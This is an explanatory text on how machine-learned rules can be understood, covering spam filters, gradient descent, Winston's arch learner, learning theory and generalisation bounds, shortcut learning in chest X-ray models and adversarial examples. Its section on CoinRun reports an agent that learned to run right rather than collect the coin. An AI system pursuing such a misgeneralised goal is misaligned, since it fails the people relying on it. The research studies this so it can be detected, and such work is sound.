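# Interpreting machines that learn concepts from examples rather than from written rules

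## Teaching a machine by examples instead of writing the rule

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing down the rule it should follow. People collect inputs, label each one with the right answer, and run a training program that adjusts a second program, the model, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Often the aim is for the model to learn a concept, which is a rule that separates inputs that fall under it from those that do not, such as spam from ordinary mail. Training usually also needs many counterexamples, which are inputs labelled as not falling under the concept.

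Most large models today are neural networks, which store what they have learned as a long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the network can look at the numbers, but finding the rule in them is much harder. A person can learn what a conventional program does by reading its code. Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes, and how close it can come to that level of understanding is still an open question.

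### A spam filter, written and learned

Kettler, in *Writing and Testing New Rules*, explains how to extend SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter that relies heavily on written rules. A rule in its format looks like this (the example is invented):

```
body      LOCAL_TRANSFER_FEE   /\btransfer fee\b/i
score     LOCAL_TRANSFER_FEE   0.1
describe  LOCAL_TRANSFER_FEE   Mentions a transfer fee
```

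The first line searches the message for the phrase, in upper or lower case. The second adds 0.1 to the message's score if the phrase appears, and the third gives the reason in English. When the total reaches a threshold (5 by default), the filter marks the message as spam. Each `\b` requires a word break, and Kettler shows that without them a search for "test" also matches "attest" and "testing". This is an ordinary bug that a person can see by reading the line and fix by typing four characters.

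The programmer Paul Graham tried both approaches to filtering spam. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending about six months writing code to spot individual signs of spam. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection and only 1.2% of the innocent mail. But the last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules caught more innocent messages. Graham then switched to counting words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 others. A short program used the counts to compute, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. To judge a new message, it combined the fifteen word probabilities furthest from 0.5. On Graham's own mail, this filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no innocent ones.

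The resulting table contained entries that no rule-writer would have included. "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. "Republic" scored 0.99, largely because it kept appearing in Nigerian scam letters. Graham gives the figures for one unusual spam message, which the filter caught with a combined probability of 0.9027, just over the cut-off of 0.9. "Republic" was one of the fifteen words that went into that figure. Without it, the other fourteen combine to about 0.09, so the correct verdict depended on something close to an accident of vocabulary. A pocket calculator is enough to discover this, because the learned rule is a list of words with a probability beside each. Graham noticed many such accidents and found that they mostly helped the filter reach the right verdict.

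People can also choose what the machine looks at and let it learn only how much weight to give each item. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues trained a filter on 1,538 labelled messages and tested it on 251 that arrived later. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of what it flagged was junk. When they added about 35 hand-picked phrases and 20 other cues, such as the sender's type of address and the hour of sending, these figures rose to 98.3% and 100%. Many of the phrases came from an existing set of written rules, which the learned filter easily beat.

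A neural network can also do without the phrase list, learning from just the messages and their labels. *A Comparison of Traditional Machine Learning Algorithms and LSTM-Based Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that an LSTM, a type of network that processes text one word at a time, sorted 503 of 517 test messages correctly. It let 4 spam messages through and flagged 10 legitimate ones. These results are good, but they don't show what in the messages the network was responding to.

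Google runs learned filters alongside written rules in Gmail. In CircleID's *Gmail is blocking 100 million more spam messages every day with AI* (2019), the product manager Neil Kumaran says learning helps to find patterns "that humans who create the rules might not catch". Such patterns are also harder to check, since a reviewer probably will not think of them either.

### How training sets the weights

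A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products and a further number, the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The result is the unit's activation on that input. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the network's input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer's activations give the answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a network as a stack of simple classifiers, and a single classifier is enough to show where the weights come from.

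Their worked example sorts film reviews. Here it is with the same numbers in a spam filter. A single unit gets two inputs, $x_1$, the number of words typical of spam, and $x_2$, the number of words typical of ordinary mail. It computes

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and $\hat{y}$, which always lies between 0 and 1, serves as the probability that the message is spam. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the bias $b$ all start at 0. The first training message has $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, and its label is spam, which counts as $y = 1$. With zeros everywhere, $z = 0$ and $\hat{y} = 0.5$, which is no better than a coin toss.

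The loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is. The usual choice here is $-\ln \hat{y}$ when the label is 1 and $-\ln(1-\hat{y})$ when it is 0. This loss is close to 0 for a confident right answer and grows without limit as a wrong answer becomes more confident. A prediction of 0.5, equivalent to a coin toss, has a loss of 0.69.

Gradient descent is a procedure for reducing the loss. For each weight, it calculates the slope of the loss (how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little) and then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. For this unit, the slope is the error times the input, $(\hat{y} - y)x$. The slope for $w_1$ is $(0.5 - 1) \times 3 = -1.5$, so with a step size of 0.1, the new weight is $0 - 0.1 \times (-1.5) = 0.15$. The same calculation changes $w_2$ to 0.1 and $b$ to 0.05. With these new values, the same message gives a $\hat{y}$ of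 0.67 and a loss of 0.40.

The change to $w_2$ looks wrong. This weight applies to words typical of ordinary mail, but those words now count as evidence *for* spam, only because two of them appeared in a spam message. Jurafsky and Martin expect further training to correct this. For example, suppose the next message is ordinary mail ($y = 0$), with none of the spam words and four of the ordinary ones. The unit gives it a 0.61 probability of being spam. The slope for $w_2$ is then $0.61 \times 4 = 2.44$, and the weight drops from 0.1 to about −0.14. The weight $w_1$ does not change, because its input was 0.

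Training a real network repeats this over a great many examples, adjusting millions or billions of weights at once. Each weight ends up as the sum of small adjustments from unrelated messages, and the size of each adjustment depended on the values of all the other weights at the time. Nobody chose the value −0.14, and only the history of the training run can fully explain why it is not −0.2.

With a single unit, the inputs have known meanings because a person decided which words to count. In a network of several layers, people fix the meaning of the input and the final answer, but not of the units in between. Training moves those units' weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the final answer. One of them may come to respond to false urgency in a message, but the code won't contain a description of what it does. Two training runs can also produce different networks. For a single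 unit the loss has only one minimum, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, but a network of several layers starts from small random weights and can settle in any of many minima.

### Winston's arches

The result of learning from examples need not be a set of numbers. Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), presented a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. Minsky and Papert (1971) go through one lesson step by step in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*. The program first described each scene as a set of objects and the relations between them. It could recognise some relations, such as support and contact, from the start. In this lesson, a teacher presented four scenes.

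| Scene | Teacher's label | What the program did to its description |
|---|---|---|
| Two upright blocks carrying a third | Arch | Stored it as the first version |
| The same, but the uprights touch | Not an arch | Marked contact between them as forbidden |
| The uprights no longer support the top block | Not an arch | Marked support as required |
| A wedge on top in place of the brick | Arch | Widened "brick" to "prism" |

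The program ended with a rule that is easy to state in English: an arch is a prism-shaped body resting on two upright blocks that do not touch each other.

The two middle scenes are what Winston called near misses. In *Lecture 15*, recorded at MIT in 2010, he describes a near miss as something that is not an arch but whose description hardly differs from that of one. Because the difference is small, the program can identify what matters. A teapot differs from an arch in too many ways for the program to do this. Winston points out that in this scheme, examples always widen the rule and near misses always narrow it.

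How far the program widened a rule depended on the classes it already had in memory. It chose "prism" in the fourth scene because that was the smallest available class that held both bricks and wedges. A more conservative program would have created the class "brick-or-wedge". Had the teacher used a pyramid, the smallest class would have been "object", which lets anything sit on top. In another lesson, the program learned "column" from stacks of three blocks and was then shown a stack of four. The only class it had that contained both three and four was "integer", so from then on a column could have any number of blocks. Each of these rules is a hypothesis, and whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the same examples is its inductive bias. A separate mathematical theory deals with how many examples it takes to rule out the wrong hypotheses. The order of the lessons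 also mattered. Minsky and Papert warn that a bad order could leave the program unable to recover, so that the teacher had to start again.

Because the result was a description, people could disagree with it. Minsky and Papert themselves remarked, without needing an experiment, that such a description falls short of an adult's idea of an arch because it contains no explicit notion of a passage or a hole.

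They were critical of programs that learn by adjusting numbers. Such a program produces an array in which, they complained, "each number itself has no separate meaning", because the weight of every factor depends on the other factors. They also suspected that no method of small successive adjustments would ever train networks of many layers, but gradient descent now does so routinely. Their complaint about meaning has held up much better. Winston's rules were readable, but a person had to supply the vocabulary of blocks, contact and support beforehand, and nobody knows how to write a good enough vocabulary for photographs or everyday prose.

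### What there is to read afterwards

A programmer reading a file of SpamAssassin rules can see each rule, its parts and, in the description line, the reason for it. But according to Kettler's guide, the developers set the scores of the standard rules with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that tries many combinations of values and keeps the better ones. A single program can therefore be partly written and partly learned. People wrote SpamAssassin's patterns, but the only reason for a pattern's score may be that it worked on a sample of mail.

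Researchers can read a trained network's training code, data and weights, but the rule it learned isn't written in any of them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand this code well. The trained network has millions of weights, and a researcher can compute every activation on any picture. But Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who could explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

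Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the rule a machine learns can be stated briefly. A player can avoid ever losing at noughts and crosses by following three rules, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, despite many instruction books. Researchers had also tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Lillicrap and Kording argue that if the world is full of arbitrary detail, any rule that copes with it will be too. This is a serious argument, but it rests on what people had failed to do by 2019, and they allow that somebody may yet succeed. It also concerns only a complete account of the rule. Whether a spam filter relies on the word "republic" is a much smaller question, and it may have an answer even if the whole rule is extremely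 long.

Most interpretability methods observe activations while the network runs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) instead gives a language model another network's weights as text, with no way to run that network, which is closer to reading source code.

Language models learn from examples in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word. Jurafsky and Martin treat this as classification, with the text so far as the input and each word in the vocabulary as a possible class. The correct label is the word that actually came next, so nobody has to label the data. In the second stage, people or other models rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A poorly rated answer works much like a counterexample. Developers may write guidelines for the raters, but in this kind of training the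 guidelines affect the model's weights only through the ratings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Computer Weekly, how and why such models gain new abilities and behave as they do is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

Evidence of which rule a network has learned comes from mathematical theory about what examples can determine, experiments on behaviour, studies of the internal workings of small and large networks, blind tests of the methods used in those studies, and machine-checked proofs like those engineers already use on written code.

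## Theory: what a set of examples can and cannot settle

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how much a set of examples can establish about a rule. It starts from the hypothesis class, the set of all the rules a learner could end up with. Each labelled example eliminates the hypotheses that disagree with it, and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called the remaining set the version space. Winston's program, by contrast, carried only a single description of an arch from scene to scene.

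### Ruling out hypotheses

Suppose a spam filter checks only whether a message mentions money, whether it contains a link, and whether its sender is unknown. Three digits, one for each attribute, then describe any message, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so 011 is a message with a link from an unknown sender that doesn't mention money. The filter can learn only conjunctions, which are rules made of conditions that must all hold. For each attribute, a rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore it, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules. Adding the rule that marks no message as spam brings the total to 28.

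| Message | Label | Hypotheses left | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Spam | 8 | None requires a no |
| 011 | Not spam | 4 | All require a mention of money |
| 101 | Not spam | 2 | All require money and a link |

The two remaining rules are "money and a link" and "money, a link and an unknown sender". They differ only on 110, a message from a known sender that mentions money and has a link, so labeling that message would eliminate one of them.

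Both counterexamples here are near misses in Winston's sense, since each differs from the spam message in one attribute. If the teacher had followed 111 with 000 instead, that example would have ruled out only one of the eight hypotheses, the rule that calls everything spam.

A positive example can eliminate a rule that is too narrow, but not one that is too broad. If the right rule is "money and a link", then only 111 and 110 are spam, and after seeing both, the learner still has four rules to choose from: "money and a link", "money", "a link" and "everything". More spam won't help, because all four rules cover every spam message. The learner could always choose the narrowest rule left, which would be right in this case, but that policy is an inductive bias, and nothing in the examples supports it.

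A learner with no bias can memorise the labels it is given but has no basis for predicting the others. There are 8 possible messages, and if a rule may label each of them either way, there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Labelling five of the messages leaves 2³ = 8 rules, one for each way of labelling the other three. For any unseen message, four of these rules label it spam and four don't. This happens whichever five messages the teacher picks and whatever their labels are.

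The same count shows that if all 256 rules are equally likely to be the right one, every learning method gets half of the unseen messages right on average. Mathematicians have proved more general versions of this result, known as no-free-lunch theorems. Real problems are nothing like a random choice among all possible rules, so a learner's success depends on how well its bias suits the problem.

A bias can also be wrong. Suppose the right rule is "money or a link", and the teacher labels 100 as spam, 010 as spam and 000 as not spam. A conjunction that covers the first two messages has to ignore both money and links, so it also covers 000. No conjunction fits all three messages, so the version space is empty even though the labels are correct. A single incorrect label can also permanently remove the right rule, which is one reason practical systems settle for a rule that fits most of the examples.

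### Learning from positive examples only

If every candidate rule is a conjunction, a learner can make up for the lack of counterexamples by choosing the narrowest rule that fits the examples. In 1967 E. Mark Gold showed that for many larger classes of rules, no policy can make up for that lack. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) traces Gold's work to a claim, now contentious, that infants learn grammar from positive examples alone.

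Gold treated a language as a set of strings. The learner receives one string at a time and, after each, guesses which language in a given class the strings come from. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its guesses are all the same and all correct. Gold called this identification in the limit. The test is demanding because the learner must succeed for every language in the class and every order of presentation, as long as each string appears at least once. The thesis *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* gives the main negative result, which is that no learner can pass the test from positive examples if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

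One version of the proof needs only the letter *a*. The class consists of every finite set of strings, plus the infinite language *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on. A teacher repeats *a* until the learner guesses the language that contains only *a*. The learner must eventually do so, because that language is in the class and repeating *a* is a legitimate way to present it. The teacher then adds *aa* and alternates the two strings until the learner guesses the language with just those two, then adds *aaa*, and so on for ever. The full sequence is a legitimate presentation of the infinite language, but the learner has changed its guess infinitely many times. It could avoid this by guessing the infinite language early on, but it would then be wrong whenever the answer was finite. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that positive examples would never contradict a guess that is too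 large.

Counterexamples remove the difficulty. The learner guesses the infinite language until it sees a string labelled as outside it. The language must then be finite, so the learner guesses the set of strings labelled as inside so far, which is eventually complete. Counterexamples also make a large difference for more realistic classes. According to Gold's abstract, in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner given labelled strings of both kinds can identify any language described by a context-sensitive grammar, a rich class of formal grammars. A learner given only strings from inside the language can't identify even the regular languages, which a machine with a small fixed memory can recognise.

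Some infinite classes can be learned from examples. Suppose each language in the class consists of all the multiples of some whole number. The smallest number in the sequence identifies the language, so a learner that always guesses the multiples of the smallest number seen so far will eventually be right. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) uses this class as an example of an impossible case. This appears to be a slip, but the paper's theorems do not depend on it.

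Karbasi and colleagues model a language as the set of all true statements and a hallucination as any output outside it. They prove that, with only true statements as examples, deciding whether a model hallucinates is exactly as hard as identifying the language. If the examples also include labelled false statements, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of languages. They see this as support for training on human feedback, but the support is fairly loose because the proof assumes a supply of labels that eventually covers every possible statement.

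Producing valid strings is much easier than identifying the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, for any countable collection of languages, an algorithm that sees only positive examples can reach a point after which every string it outputs is new and valid. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) calls this result surprising, given how negative the results on identification are. A language model could therefore keep writing valid sentences indefinitely, even if its training data did not determine which language it was learning.

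### How many examples are enough

Gold's learner must be exactly right but has no time limit. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, proposed a more practical standard. Examples are drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution, and the learner has a limited number of steps. With probability at least 1 − 1/*h*, it must find a program that never wrongly answers yes and that misses at most a fraction 1/*h* of the positive examples drawn from that distribution. Raising *h* makes the standard stricter but requires more time. Valiant proved that a machine can learn conjunctions to this standard from positive examples alone, by keeping the narrowest rule that covers them.

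Researchers now call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, and usually split *h* into two numbers. The error tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable error rate, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of learning a hypothesis that exceeds it. A simple PAC result covers any finite hypothesis class $H$ with $|H|$ members, assuming that the $m$ training examples are independent random draws and that the learner finds a hypothesis that agrees with all of them.

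Call a hypothesis bad if its error rate is above $\varepsilon$. The probability that a bad hypothesis agrees with one random example is below $1-\varepsilon$, so the probability that it agrees with all $m$ is below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the probability that even one of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

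$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

For the 28 conjunctions, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this comes to 20 × (3.33 + 4.61), or 159 examples. A good teacher could identify the right conjunction with four, but random draws repeat messages and can easily omit one that the learner needs.

A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. The natural logarithm of this number is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, so for the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ the formula gives about 2.2 × 10¹¹ examples, or more than 200 per weight. Real networks learn from far fewer examples. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, put the most efficient use of computing power at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight.

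Even with enough examples, a learner may not be able to find the rule in a reasonable time. Valiant illustrates this with secret-key encryption. The encryption function is easy to compute, but if the cipher is secure, nobody can feasibly work out even an approximation to it from examples.

### Why networks need fewer

The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, and a learner can do well with fewer. Its number for networks is so high because it treats every setting of the weights alike. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that only some of the settings that fit a network's training data also get new data right. A network can even fit training data with random labels. In this respect it is close to the learner with 256 rules, so some bias, rather than the size of its hypothesis class, must explain why training usually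 finds a good setting.

One way to put a bias into the mathematics is to give each hypothesis $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, chosen before anyone looks at the examples. The proof then shares out the allowance $\delta$ among the hypotheses in proportion to their priors, instead of equally. For a learner that makes some mistakes on its training data, the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

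$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

Here $\hat{R}(h)$ is the error rate on the training examples and $R(h)$ is the error rate on new examples from the same distribution. If every hypothesis has the same prior, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $\ln|H|$ again. But the prior can favour hypotheses with short descriptions. With such a prior, if some standard method compresses the trained network to $C$ bits, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$. The penalty then depends on how much the trained network can be compressed, so it is small even for a billion weights if they follow a simple enough pattern.

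PAC-Bayes theory extends this to a learner that picks its network at random from a distribution $Q$, which training produces. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard theorem, in which both error rates become averages over $Q$ and the square root becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{m}}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far training has moved the distribution away from the prior. When $Q$ is a single network, it equals $\ln(1/P(h))$.

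A bound is vacuous if it is no better than random guessing. In 2023 Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, but only by compressing the models so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues counted tokens instead of whole documents as examples, which makes $m$, the number of examples, far larger and allows gentler compression. Storing each weight of Meta's LLaMA2 models in 2 bits was enough to obtain non-vacuous bounds. They proved that the model's first choice for the next token is wrong at most 47.50% of the time for the version with 7 billion weights, and at most 58.26% for the version with 70 billion. Guessing is wrong 99.99% of the time. The larger model fits the text better, but the penalty for its size outweighs this, so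 the bounds are a poor way to rank models. They also cover only new continuations of passages already in the dataset, not new passages.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level method. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2, and their bound allows the average loss on new tokens to be at most 1.8 higher. By comparison, guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11. They also estimated how much information models take in during training and found that it grows more slowly than the amount of data, which would explain why larger models trained on more data can have tighter bounds. They leave open why training stores so little information.

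Two papers from 2026 try to avoid heavy compression. Bazinet and colleagues leave the network as it is and train a simpler stand-in with a good bound of its own. Whenever the network is wrong, either the stand-in is wrong too or the two disagree, so the network's error rate is at most the stand-in's error rate plus their rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement takes only unlabelled data. They applied this to image classifiers and to GPT-2 sorting Amazon reviews. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases the penalty on the number of features the network uses, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. For GPT-2 Small, the bound on the loss was 14.84 bits per token, against 15.62 for guessing. With a smaller sample, the bound became vacuous.

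The strongest of these results concerns fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started from a language model with 4 billion weights. They first trained a teacher model on problems whose answers a program can check. Then they trained a student to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, which they rounded to five levels. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. Only the changes to the original model count towards the penalty. For the mathematics student, the penalty implies that all the changes fit into about a kilobyte at most. With a more ordinary method of fine-tuning, the bounds were vacuous.

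This argument holds only if the original model is independent of the training problems, which is hard to confirm when the problems come from public collections. Zhu and colleagues also note that nobody has shown such severe compression works for models many times larger.

### What a bound on error covers

All of these bounds limit the average error, but a rule with a low average error can still fail on every input of one kind. Suppose the right spam rule is "money and a link", and messages of type 110 make up 1% of the mail. The probability that 159 random training messages include none of them is about 20%. If that happens, a learner that prefers narrow rules may settle on "money, a link and an unknown sender". Its error rate is 1%, within the guaranteed 5%, but it gets every 110 message wrong.

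The bounds also apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the training examples. If spammers start to use hijacked accounts of people the user knows, the share of 110 messages in the mail might rise to 30%. The filter's error rate would then also rise to 30%, although neither the filter nor the right rule has changed. This kind of difference between training inputs and inputs in use is called a distribution shift. Behavioural experiments create such shifts on purpose to find out which rule a system follows. Zhu and colleagues state that their guarantee fails under a shift without labelled examples from the new setting.

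The penalty for complexity disappears with such examples, as it does with any fresh test set, because the learner did not use them to choose its hypothesis. The LSTM spam filter described earlier got 14 of 517 test messages wrong, or 2.7%. If those messages were independent random draws and played no part in training, then by a standard inequality its true error rate is at most 8.1%, with 95% confidence. The calculation is simple and requires no knowledge of the network. For estimating how often a system will be wrong, a test set is usually better than a compression bound, which is mainly useful for helping to explain why learning from examples works.

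Neither calculation identifies the rule. The compression bound depends on the number of training errors, the number of examples and the compressed size of the network, so two networks that match on all three get the same guarantee even if they compute different rules. A person also may not be able to understand a description that is short in this sense. The changes to Zhu and colleagues' mathematics model would fit on a printed page, but the page would contain a list of rounded numbers that have an effect only in combination with 4 billion other weights.

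## Behavioural experiments: finding the rule a system really follows

A researcher who can't read a system's rule can still test guesses about it. The method compares the intended rule with a rival that also fits the training examples. The researcher finds inputs on which the two disagree, runs the system on them and sees which rule its answers match. In the earlier spam example, a few messages that mention money and contain a link but come from known senders would show whether the filter also requires an unknown sender.

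Researchers call this kind of evaluation a stress test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three versions. One compares accuracy across subgroups of the ordinary test data, and another uses data that differ from the training data in a known way. The third and most precise changes one thing about an input and checks whether the answer changes. A rival rule that relies on an accidental cue is called a shortcut.

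### Chest X-rays and hospital cues

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two. A neural network could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from.

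The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on new images from the two sources mixed together, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse on each of its own sources separately (0.805 and 0.733), where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Ranking the mixed images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

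These figures suggest a shortcut, but hospitals differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same hospitals | AUC on Indiana images |
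|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but this gain did not carry over to images from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so it is less certain that performance there fell. A separate network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

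Two years later, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined a more extreme case. Several published COVID-19 detectors had learned from positive images from one source, largely figures in scientific papers, and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way, the networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

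They then edited individual X-rays. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions toward the class of the image each marker came from, and the shift was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, presumably because patients were positioned differently in the two sources. The networks may also have used real signs of disease, since their attention maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues estimated that such signs accounted for less than half of the performance.

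### Equal scores, different rules

In these X-ray collections, the shortcut improved the score on held-out images, so training would tend to favour it. D'Amour and colleagues studied cases where the held-out score doesn't distinguish between candidate models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere.

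Researchers trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet with the same data, design and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the networks' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted ones. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, two of these networks gave different answers for about half the images.

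A larger model, first trained on 300 million other images, was much more accurate on pixelated images (55.5%) and varied less, though its standard deviation was still about nine times as large as on ordinary images. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, identical except for the seed used in fine-tuning, also varied more on a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test set. A hospital that bought one of the ten could not tell from its standard score how well it would work with that camera.

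### The agent that ran past the coin

A system that acts can also learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward.

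The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a loss of ability, where the agent gets stuck or dies.

One formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$, its sequence of states and actions. $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the average probability of that path across agents that pursue various possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is the average across policies with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. In a small grid world, where both can be computed, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised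 a route and got lost had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is impractical for a game like CoinRun, so researchers instead judge whether the agent is goal-directed by watching it.

The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than following the rule "run to the right". To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and continued right. The system also contained a critic, a component that estimates how good each situation is and guides the training of the component that chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. The two components had therefore learned different wrong rules from the same rewards.

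In another game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape mattered, and a person might well have guessed that shape did.

### Cues that people cannot see

A person can notice a metal token or a coin, but usually not the changes in an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered so that a network gets it wrong. Many researchers regarded these examples as glitches, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often change cues that really do predict the label.

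Their definitions make this precise for two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ here is any number computed from the image $x$. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some positive $\rho$. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst small change $\delta$ allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

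A feature that meets the first condition but not the second helps on ordinary images but fails under attack. Standard training does not penalize a model for using it.

To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and chose a different class as its target. They then altered the image very slightly, until an existing network assigned it to the target class, and labelled it as that class. In one version every class had a fixed target, so that, for example, all the dogs might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on the original test photographs with their correct labels. If it had learned from what people can see, it would have called the dogs cats and got nearly everything wrong, but it got 43.7%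 right. A network trained with randomly chosen targets got 63.3% right, and one trained normally got 95.3%.

The fixed-target result is more convincing, because a little visible information can leak through in the random version. Both results show that the invisible cues can be enough to classify real photographs, but they don't measure how much a normally trained network relies on them. Ilyas and colleagues also allow that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of this kind adversarial bugs and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

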